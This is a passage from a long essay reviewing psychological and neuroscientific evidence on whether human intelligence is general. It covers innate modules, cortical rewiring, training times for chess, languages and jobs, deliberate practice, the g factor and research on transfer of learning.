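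The result counts against the theory that all permissions are alike, but the groups were small. Success rates on even the two worst versions were also above the 5–30% that is usual for rules about facts, so permission may account for part of the improvement. Dan Sperber and colleagues offered another explanation in 1995, that people check whichever cases seem relevant. They obtained high success rates with some purely descriptive rules by making the exceptions more interesting. A law about wearing a rock to stay at home is also odd, and a participant may not see what breaking it would mean.

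Even if reasoning about cheats is a distinct skill, it might be learned. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that language models also reason more accurately when a problem's content supports the logical answer. This doesn't show where the human pattern comes from, because the models learned from text by people, who may have the evolved module for cheats. But it does show that a learner without that module can treat logically identical problems differently.

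Evidence from brain damage has a similar weakness. Cosmides and colleagues point out that an injury can impair reasoning about bargains while sparing reasoning about precautions. But a stroke can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech and writing, even though people don't inherit a module for reading. Selective damage therefore doesn't show that the lost ability had its own inherited module.

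### What infants expect

Research on infants avoids some of these problems because infants have had less time to learn. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others hold that people are born with core knowledge, a few basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes a hidden trick let it swing all the way, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had seen that movement many times. They seem to have expected the hidden box to stay where it was and stop the screen.

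Critics have objected that a longer look needn't mean surprise, and five months is long enough to learn something about objects. But the inherited part could be incomplete. Burkart and colleagues describe core knowledge as a set of evolved domains that experience fills in, which makes it a starting point for learning about objects.

### Cortex with new work

In blind people, parts of the brain that have lost their usual input often stay active, which suggests that evolution did not assign each part a fixed job. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found in 1996 that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of people who lost their sight early in life. To test whether this activity contributes to reading, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the region with magnetic pulses in 1997. Blind readers then made mistakes, while sighted people identifying raised letters by touch did not. In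 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged this part of her brain on both sides, though her sense of touch was otherwise normal.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected visual input to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. Surgeons removed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the input from the ear, and the fibres grew into the pathway to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether ferrets could see with the rewired auditory cortex. They rewired one hemisphere and used the normal one to train the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere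 could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light.

These results suggest that different areas of cortex learn in similar ways and that an area's input largely determines what it does. But in a further study by Cohen's group, disrupting the visual cortex did not impair Braille reading in people who had lost their sight after age 14. The ferrets' rerouted fibres also kept much of their spatial order, so that experiment doesn't contradict LeCun's prediction that a child with a scrambled optic nerve would never see well.

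### Reading and other recent skills

Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people never learned to read, so natural selection could not have produced a part of the brain specialised for reading. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) also treats writing and Arabic numerals as cultural inventions, because they began in one or a few places, spread by contact and are missing from some cultures. Yet practised reading meets several of Fodor's criteria for a mental module. It is fast, and it is almost impossible for a practised reader to look at a familiar word without reading it.

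The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this by proposing that learning to read repurposes a patch of the left visual cortex that originally helped to recognise objects and faces. The patch lies in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. In better readers, the patch responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces. Most of the brain changes that came with literacy also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

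Dehaene thinks that the older function limits what the circuit can learn. Children often confuse b with d, which makes sense if the circuit evolved to recognise an object from either side. He therefore partly agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that people learn best what resembles an older skill. But readers overcome the confusion, and through mathematics and science people have extended the same process to subjects their ancestors never dealt with.

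Burkart and colleagues call inherited mechanisms primary modules, and learned skills that have become automatic, such as chess and algebra, secondary modules. The two can look alike because both are quick and effortless, and the researchers allow that some or all of the special-purpose mechanisms psychologists attribute to people may be secondary. They suggest telling them apart by how much they vary, since an inherited module should be much the same in every member of the species, while learned skills differ from person to person and between populations.

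### How a general learner could evolve

This leaves the question of why selection would produce a general learner at all. A specialised device does its job reliably, whereas general learning is slow, needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and may produce nothing useful. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, traces the puzzle to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought that abstract intelligence was of no use to ancestral humans and concluded that only intelligent design could explain it. Pinker answers that ancestral humans survived by working out how things behave, for example to build traps or remove poison from plants, and that people could later apply the same abilities to abstract subjects by analogy. Selection would then have favoured the ability to solve new problems. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*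 makes the related argument that specialised modules evolve when the same situation recurs, as when each winter kills the birds that stored too little food, but innovation by definition deals with new situations.

General learning mechanisms certainly exist in other animals. *Darwin in Mind* cites the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which explains results on foraging in honeybees, avoidance in goldfish and reasoning in people. In its usual form it is

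$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $V$ is how strongly a signal predicts an outcome, and $\Delta V$ is how much $V$ changes after one experience. The bracket is the difference between the outcome that occurred, $\lambda$, and what all the signals present had predicted, so an animal learns most when it is most surprised. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast it learns for the particular signal and outcome.

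Even this rule needs an inherited bias to fit the facts. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then fell ill later avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks. Rats that received electric shocks did the opposite. The speed of learning must depend on which signal is paired with which outcome, and the original rule has no term for this pairing.

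Burkart and colleagues base their account on biases of this kind. They accept that an unguided general learner would be overwhelmed by possibilities, but they think selection can guide one without building a complete module for each problem. For example, infants prefer to look at faces, and young animals attend to whatever their mothers are handling. In species that learn a great deal from others, experienced adults provide the guidance, so selection for social learning also improves general learning. Burkart and colleagues find the current evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, though they want better tests, particularly in primates.

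Part of that evidence is that animals which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence in this sense is a statistical abstraction, and that we can't infer from it how minds work or how they evolved. The objection seems right about the correlations, but it doesn't affect the evidence from learned skills.

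### Bias and range

There is good evidence that people inherit biases that make some things easier to learn than others. The claim that people can learn only a limited range of tasks goes further, because it requires that some tasks stay out of reach however long a person practises. Garcia's rats may have had such a limit. A possible human example is absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Adults rarely acquire it unless they had musical training as young children, though this only limits when people can learn it.

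Biases that people have overcome are easier to find. Cosmides and colleagues point out that the Earth seems flat and motionless to people, and that solid objects don't seem to be mostly empty space. Schoolchildren now learn otherwise in physics lessons.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that physics is close to a survival task because it reuses circuits for space and quantity. But their claim that people learn only nearby tasks would then exclude very little, since it is hard to say what is far from hunting and gathering if physics, algebra and reading are all close to it. They also grant that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things" and mainly object to calling this ability general. They still lack an example of a simply structured task that people can't learn. For a fair comparison, a machine would have to do well at that task with no more data, memory or speed than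 a person has. Chess doesn't qualify because the programs that beat Carlsen search far more positions than he can.

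## How much training people need to become competent

A simpler argument for human narrowness, which doesn't involve evolution, is that people need extensive training for most tasks and a truly general intelligence wouldn't. Psychologists and labour statisticians have measured how long people take to learn many tasks, so we can check the first claim. Training time depends on the task and, even more, on how well the person has to do it.

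### Hours to a high standard

Chess is a useful first example because its ratings put weak amateurs and world champions on one scale. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had studied and played in each year of their chess careers. The 34 players whose progress to a rating of 2,200, the level of a master, could be timed took 11,053 hours on average, which is more than ten years at 20 hours a week. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The players reported these hours from memory, so the figures are inexact, but memory errors alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

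Languages take less time. The US Foreign Service Institute, which has taught diplomats for some 70 years, allows 24 to 30 weeks, or 600 to 750 class hours, to reach professional working proficiency in the languages most like English, such as Danish and Dutch. This is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Japanese takes about 2,200 class hours. Ordinary study is much less intensive, and according to *American Diplomacy and the Foreign Language Challenge* (2008), the average American with a degree in a foreign language would probably reach only level 2 or a little below.

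Surgeons take the longest to train. An American general surgeon spends about four years at college, four at medical school and at least five in residency, a period of supervised hospital training in which they may work up to 80 hours a week. US airlines can normally hire only pilots with at least 1,500 hours of flying experience, but rules like this are a poor measure of how long learning takes. Congress extended the requirement to co-pilots after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, although both pilots on that flight already had more than 1,500 hours. In Europe, a co-pilot can qualify for airliners with 240 hours of training in aircraft and simulators.

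### Whether practice explains who becomes an expert

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that differences in practice largely explain differences in skill, even among experts. At a music academy in West Berlin, they compared ten violinists whom the staff thought capable of international solo careers, ten good students from the same department, and ten who were training to be music teachers. By the age of 18, the three groups had practised alone for an average of 7,410, 5,301 and 3,420 hours. Ericsson and his colleagues called the important kind of practice "deliberate", meaning effortful exercises designed to improve performance. They gave inborn ability almost no role apart from height and body size.

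Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) turned this into the "10,000-hour rule". *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) rejects the rule. Ericsson and Harwell found no threshold at 10,000 hours, and Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours of practice.

The violin result has also held up only in part. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists in each group. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists didn't know that there were groups. The least accomplished violinists had again practised much less, averaging 4,558 hours by age 18. But the best violinists had averaged 8,224 hours, fewer than the 9,844 hours of the good ones. With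 groups this small, the gap between the top two could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the best violinists became the best by practising more.

For a broader test, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's performance we could predict from their hours alone. Here it is about 12%. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give slightly different figures after a correction:

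| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The percentages all concern differences between people, so the professions row doesn't show that doctors and pilots hardly benefit from training. That row also depends on only seven results from 321 people. Suppose four pianists each practise for 5,000 hours and reach four different levels. Their hours explain none of the difference between them, yet none of them could play without that practice. Hambrick and colleagues point out that practice can transform one person's performance regardless of how much it explains the differences between people. They cite a college student who could at first repeat about 7 random digits and, after more than 200 hours of training, could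 repeat 79.

Ericsson and Harwell object that the 2014 analysis counted far too much as deliberate practice, including competitions. In the studies that met their stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance. Adjusting for unreliable measurement raises the figure to 61%, because errors in people's reported hours make a correlation look weaker than it is. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own, after citing some of them for years as evidence for his theory. They also show that he wavered on whether a teacher has to design deliberate practice. Macnamara and Maitra asked their violinists separately about teacher-designed practice, and it predicted skill no better than solitary practice.

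The 61% looks like an upper estimate, because it comes from a small selection of studies and a large statistical adjustment. Accomplished people may also overestimate their past practice. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance when people recalled their hours in interviews, but only 5% when someone had logged the hours at the time. Both sides agree that becoming an expert takes years of work, but they disagree about whether the same years of work would make most people experts.

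### Jobs that take a month to learn

Many jobs take far less training than mastering the violin or chess. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), 1.7% of American workers have jobs that take only a short demonstration of up to four hours to learn, and another 34.2% have jobs that take up to a month. The second group includes 96% of cashiers, 84% of people who stock shelves and fill orders, and 72% of waiters. These times cover the minimum education, training and experience a worker needs for "basic performance" in the job.

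Other jobs take much longer. The bureau's *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023) reports that 53.7% of workers needed more than a year of preparation in 2022. The share was 17% in food preparation and serving and 93% in business and finance. The bureau advises against comparing surveys from different years, so we can't combine these figures precisely. But it seems that over a third of American workers could learn their jobs in a month or less, and about half needed more than a year.

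O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, sorts occupations into five "job zones" by the preparation they need. Jobs in the first zone, such as dishwasher and barista, take at most a few months of preparation. Those in the fifth, such as lawyer and neurologist, usually take more than four years. O*NET puts counter and rental clerks in the second zone, where people need up to a year of working with experienced colleagues, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 77% of these clerks need no more than a month. The two sources probably use different standards for when a clerk has learned the job. A clerk who can serve a customer after three weeks may still need help with an unusual return after six months.

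American disability law relies on people's ability to learn simple work quickly. *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work* explains that the Social Security Administration classes a job as unskilled if people can learn it in a month or less. When a claimant can no longer do their old job, officials consider whether they could do another, which for many claimants means an unskilled one. The system therefore assumes that an adult who has spent decades in one occupation can learn a quite different one within weeks.

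These short times leave out a great deal of earlier learning. A new cashier can already talk, count, handle small objects and tell when a customer is annoyed. A month is enough to learn the job only because of these skills, and someone who started with nothing would need far longer. But job statistics overstate how long it takes to learn a single task. Medical students can learn to stitch a wound in an afternoon or two, years before anyone lets them operate alone. No agency collects figures on how long people take to learn a card game or a new washing machine, because hardly anyone would call it training.

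### Why the first hours count for most

Learning is usually fastest at the beginning. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reviewed experiments on many different skills and found that the time people took over a task tended to follow what they called the power law of practice:

$$T_n = a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $T_n$ is the time taken on the $n$th attempt, $a$ is the time taken on the first, and $b$ sets how fast the person improves. Suppose a new clerk needs 100 seconds to fill in a form the first time, and $b$ is 0.4. On the tenth attempt the form takes $100 \times 10^{-0.4}$, or about 40 seconds. Every further tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by the same 60%, which amounts to fewer and fewer seconds:

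| Attempt | Time (seconds) | Saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The clerk's time per form falls more between the first form and the tenth than over the next 9,990, but the improvement never quite stops. Edward Crossman reported in 1959 that workers who made cigars by machine were still getting faster after a million cigars. Long practice therefore doesn't by itself show that a task is hard to learn, because people may be practising for only the last few per cent of improvement.

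The exact formula is open to question. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that individuals mostly follow an exponential curve, and that a power law appears when researchers average many people's results. People improve fastest at the start under either formula.

Chess ratings show the same diminishing returns. In Gobet and Campitelli's data, players with ten times as many hours of playing and studying with others were rated 243 points higher on average, enough to score about 80% in a match against the weaker player. For players without a coach, their formula predicts a rating of 1,675 after 1,000 hours and 1,918 after 10,000. Since a beginner may rate below 1,000, the first 1,000 hours appear to add several times as many points as the next 9,000. The data compare different players rather than tracking the same players over time, so they are only a rough guide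 to how any one player improves.

### Basic, professional and elite standards

Much of the disagreement about how much training people need goes away once we specify the standard of competence. Basic competence means doing a task acceptably, perhaps slowly and with some help. Professional competence means doing it reliably enough that others can depend on the result, including when something goes wrong. Elite performance means doing it better than nearly everyone else who takes the activity seriously. Newcomers can play a legal game of chess after an afternoon, and student pilots commonly make their first solo flight after 10 to 20 hours of lessons, but they are still far from being chess masters or airline captains.

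People need extensive training for elite performance and for many professions, but often not for basic competence. Most tasks don't require extensive training to do competently if we count the ordinary things people do at home and in unskilled work.

Elite training times are also weaker evidence than they look. A chess rating depends on results against other players, so if everyone at 2,200 doubled their practice and improved equally, their ratings would stay about the same. The 11,053 hours therefore reflect how hard other people work at chess as well as how hard chess is to learn. The same is true of training times for violinists who compete for a few solo careers. An FSI examination or an operation on a burst appendix doesn't get harder when other people improve, so languages and surgery are better examples for anyone defending the claim.

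Starting age also matters most at the highest levels of chess. Among Gobet and Campitelli's players, 24% of those who took up chess seriously by age 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with 1.8% of those who started later. The gap was smaller at a rating of 2,000, a strong national level, which 75.6% of the early starters and 54.5% of the late starters reached. Children who start early may also have more talent or keener parents, so starting age itself probably accounts for only part of the difference.

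### What other people already know

A month is enough to train a cashier partly because somebody already knows the job and can explain it. Without that help, even intelligent and highly motivated adults can fail at tasks that local people find routine. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects such cases in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then began to gather and grind their own nardoo. The fern contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they seem to have left out the steps that make it safe to eat. They ate a good deal of it and grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

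Removing poison from plants is one of Pinker's examples of ancestral problem-solving. Burke and Wills had weeks to work out how to do it, and their lives depended on it, but they failed. The Yandruwandha probably didn't work it out in one lifetime either. Henrich thinks such methods build up over generations, as people copy what successful neighbours do, often without knowing why it works.

Another of his cases is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, whose ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island in 1846. All 129 men died, in a region where the Netsilik Inuit raised families. This case is less clear, because local hunting might not have fed so many men even if they had known what the Netsilik knew, and many of them may have been ill. Roald Amundsen and six companions spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and emerged in good health. Amundsen had learned from the Netsilik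 how to dress in furs and travel with dogs. So a Norwegian adult could readily learn these skills if he had someone to teach him.

An experiment with young children suggests that people are unusually well equipped for this kind of learning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees both got roughly 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The experimenters were human, which favoured the children, and two years in a human family had already given the children a lot of social training. Even so, they were far ahead of the chimpanzees in learning from others at an age when they had no general lead in handling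 the physical world.

### Training time and breadth

Long training limits how many things one person can do well. A working life of 40 years has 480 months, enough in principle to learn 480 jobs that take a month each. At 2,000 hours a year, it has 80,000 hours, enough to become a master at about seven games as demanding as chess. Both estimates ignore forgetting, which would lower them considerably. A surgeon's training takes about 13 years, which largely explains her narrow performance breadth.

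Those 13 years are compatible with wide learning breadth, but they don't show that she has it. The job statistics can't settle the question either, because they measure how long each job takes to learn for the people who do it, and people tend to choose work that suits them. FSI's experience is more useful because a diplomat's next posting largely determines which language they study, so the same person may learn Danish for one posting and Japanese for another. Diplomats are a selected group, but the government doesn't select them for their talent for a particular language.

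The range of skills a person can learn is also narrower at the elite standard. The chess players who practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters had practised longer than the slowest master needed to, so lack of time can't fully explain why they fell short.

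## How far ability and learning carry over between tasks in people

Two large bodies of psychological evidence on how far ability and learning carry over between tasks seem to conflict. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as if each person used a single ability for all of them. But when people practise one mental skill, they rarely get better at unrelated ones.

### The general factor

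The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the rest. Researchers have since found the same pattern across all kinds of mental tests, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls it one of the best-established findings in psychology. The correlations between four tests might look like this (the figures are invented, and tidier than real ones):

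| | Pattern puzzles | Arithmetic | Copying symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.30 |

All six correlations are positive. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, accounts for them. To extract it, researchers give each test a loading $\lambda$, which is the correlation between the test and the factor. They choose the loadings so that the product of any two comes as close as possible to the correlation $r$ between those two tests:

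$$r_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

In this table the products fit exactly, so we can find a loading by hand. For vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with puzzles and with arithmetic, then divide by the correlation between puzzles and arithmetic. The other two loadings cancel out and leave the square of the vocabulary loading, $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for copying symbols.

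Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that g explains. The average here is about 44%, and in real collections of varied tests it is usually between 40% and 50%. Spearman attributed the rest to abilities specific to each test, as *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* explains, though some of it is measurement error. Later researchers added group factors, such as verbal ability, because similar tests correlate more strongly than g alone predicts.

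Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy that every test draws on, and others who believe in a single capacity have suggested mental speed or working memory. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that these accounts treat a factor extracted from differences among people as something inside each person. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a century of research has produced no consensus on where such a capacity comes from.

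Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, thought that tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of small processes. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 processes, half of what each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. This produces a general factor even though the mind has no single general ability. In a newer version by Kovacs and Conway, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours, tests draw on widely used processes more often than on specialised ones. *Network Models* reports an objection to Thomson's version. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards should use much the same processes, but scores on the two are often only modestly correlated.

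Abilities might also strengthen one another as people grow up. Someone with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and someone who reasons well can work out what new words mean. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a test of this idea with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The rival accounts tested don't predict this. But the researchers only observed development, and didn't teach anyone extra words to see whether reasoning improved.

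All three explanations can produce the same table of correlations, and more than one may be true. Under any of them, g describes differences between people and doesn't measure how general a mind is. If everyone's scores fell by half, the correlations would stay the same. A population of identical people would have no g, because their scores wouldn't differ, yet each of them could be as versatile as any of us. Pocket calculators with unequally drained batteries would show a strong general factor across addition, division and square roots, even though they can only calculate. The same caution applies to the general factor that researchers have found in the scores of AI models.

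We also can't infer from g whether practice at one task helps with another. People with long arms usually have long legs, but surgically lengthening someone's legs doesn't lengthen their arms. To find out whether learning carries over, researchers have to train people on one task and test them on a different one.

### Rectangles and darts

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying a demanding subject such as Latin strengthened the mind for everything else. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments that gave strong evidence against this. In one, a handful of people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After long practice, in some cases more than a thousand guesses, they were much more accurate. When they were tested on other shapes, their estimates had generally improved less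 than for rectangles, and some people hadn't improved at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with it.

The element that two tasks share can also be an idea. In 1908 Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. He explained this to half of the boys, and at first the explanation made no difference. When he changed the depth of the water, the boys who had heard it adjusted much better.

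### The radiation problem

Judd's boys had an obvious reason to think about refraction when the water level changed. Often, though, people have to notice for themselves that something they know is relevant, which is difficult. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this difficulty in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of the 50 students who saw the puzzle on its own thought of this.

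Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Small groups can use the roads safely, but a large force would set off the mines, so the general divides his army, sends one group down each road, and has them all arrive together. When the researchers told students that the story might give them a hint, 76% solved the tumour problem. Some students instead read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way to put on an impressive parade, and 49% found the solution.

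In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Two of those three gave only a partial solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. Without the irrelevant stories, 43% had the solution before any hint and 76% had it after. These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

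So most of the students had the knowledge they needed and could apply it, but didn't realise it was relevant. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics and programming often use one worked example to solve another problem, but that people do this much less often when the example and the problem come from different fields and look dissimilar.

Whether the fortress story is a case of far transfer depends on what "far" means. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), argue that a century of debate made little progress because researchers compared studies that differed in too many ways. They list nine dimensions, three of which concern what carries over: whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or approach, and whether people have to recall the right knowledge unprompted. The other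 six concern how much the subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format (such as writing or speech) change between learning and use. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, the subject changed from war to medicine and the purpose from memorising to solving a problem, but people took the test in the same place, soon after reading the story. Even so, many missed the connection, and in ordinary life people may need an idea years after they learned it.

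### Brain training, chess and music

Working-memory training seems the most likely kind of training to produce far transfer, because many tasks require people to keep several things in mind. In a typical exercise, the trainee hears a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places back, then three, and so on. If g is largely working memory, as some psychologists think, enough of this training should make people better at almost everything.

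Cognitive training makes people better at exercises similar to the ones they practised. *Is Cognitive Training Effective for Improving Executive Functions in Preschoolers* includes an experiment in which four-year-olds did 25 sessions of visual memory training. Afterwards they were 0.89 standard deviations ahead of untrained children on a similar memory task, but 0.16 standard deviations behind them on reasoning puzzles.

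*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises the results of many such programmes, drawing on an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses with 21,968 participants in all. The table gives the average benefit on distant tests, in standard deviations. The first column of results uses every kind of control group. The second uses only active control groups, which did another activity instead of the training, and corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

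| Training | All control groups | Active controls, corrected | Samples in corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 15 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 | 17 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 3 |
| All types of training | 0.12 | 0.00 | – |

An effect of 0.12 would be small even if real, about 1.8 points on an IQ scale. It disappears with active controls because a passive control group only takes the tests twice, while the trainees also get attention from the researchers and expect to improve. Gobet and Sala estimate that this placebo effect can be as large as 0.15 to 0.20 in working-memory training. *An investigation of far and near transfer* reports a direct example, in which trainees who played a visual learning game improved on three of six distant tests, but an active control group improved just as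 much.

Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group affects the measured benefit. Jacky Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between studies with active and passive controls. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis with the same result, although it also describes the evidence for far transfer as "practically non-existent". Gobet and Sala reply that Au's group counted some studies more than once and combined far transfer with near transfer, where Gobet and Sala find little or no placebo effect. They also think many active controls aren't demanding enough. In a group of studies with unusually large benefits, for instance, control participants often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Even if Au's group is right about controls, the effect size is still only about 0.12.

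For chess, the corrected figure is based on only three samples, but a large English trial had a similar result. John Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to teach chess for 30 weeks or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils were no better at mathematics than the control group. The control group was passive, which should have made a benefit easier to find.

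Barnett and Ceci would object to the bottom row of the table because they think a single average for far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala answer that the results vary no more than chance would produce, so there is no sign that some programmes work and others don't. That is a good answer for the programmes tested so far, but most of these train a narrow set of tasks for weeks or months, so the average may not apply to years of broad education.

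### What a year of school does

School is the clearest case in which training seems to raise scores on intelligence tests. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of education raised scores by about one to five IQ points, depending on how the researchers measured the effect. The meta-analysis covered 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*.

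The highest estimate, 5.23 points, comes from studies of school-entry dates. Two children born a few weeks apart may start school a year apart, so researchers can compare children of almost the same age who have had different amounts of schooling. Studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer give an average of 2.06 points. A Norwegian law raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis that estimated the benefit at 3.7 points per year of schooling, based on intelligence tests that over 100,000 Norwegian men took for military service at 19.

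The lowest estimate, 1.20 points for a year of higher education, is also the least secure. It comes from studies comparing people who had the same earlier test score but then spent different lengths of time in education. Test scores are imprecise, so those who stayed on may already have been more able than their scores suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds a smaller benefit after correcting for this problem.

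The gains from basic schooling seem real, but they may not be far transfer. Intelligence tests include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling could also improve reasoning scores by teaching better strategies and test-taking skills. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. The best explanation of the data was that education had raised scores on particular tests directly and had not raised g. This is one sample of older people, and the study doesn't show what happened to them at school. But the finding fits the brain-training results, and together they suggest that school improves many separate skills, some of which are useful almost everywhere.

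### Learning faster the next time

Nearly all these studies test what people can already do, without letting them learn during the test. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz argued that such tests miss much of the benefit of earlier learning. They call the usual method "sequestered problem solving" because participants, like a jury shut away from outside information, can't look anything up, ask a colleague or learn from a failed attempt. Employers expect new staff to learn what they don't know on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz would therefore measure "preparation for future learning", how quickly or how well people learn something new when they have the usual sources of help.

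In one experiment, some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic studies of memory, while others summarised a textbook chapter about the same studies. Both groups then heard a lecture on memory. When they later predicted the results of a new experiment, the students who had analysed the data did much better. But students who analysed the data twice and never heard the lecture did very badly. The analysis had prepared students to learn from the lecture, and a test given before the lecture would not have shown this. Similarly, in research on people who switched from one text editor to another, experience with the first editor helped much more on the second day than on the first day.

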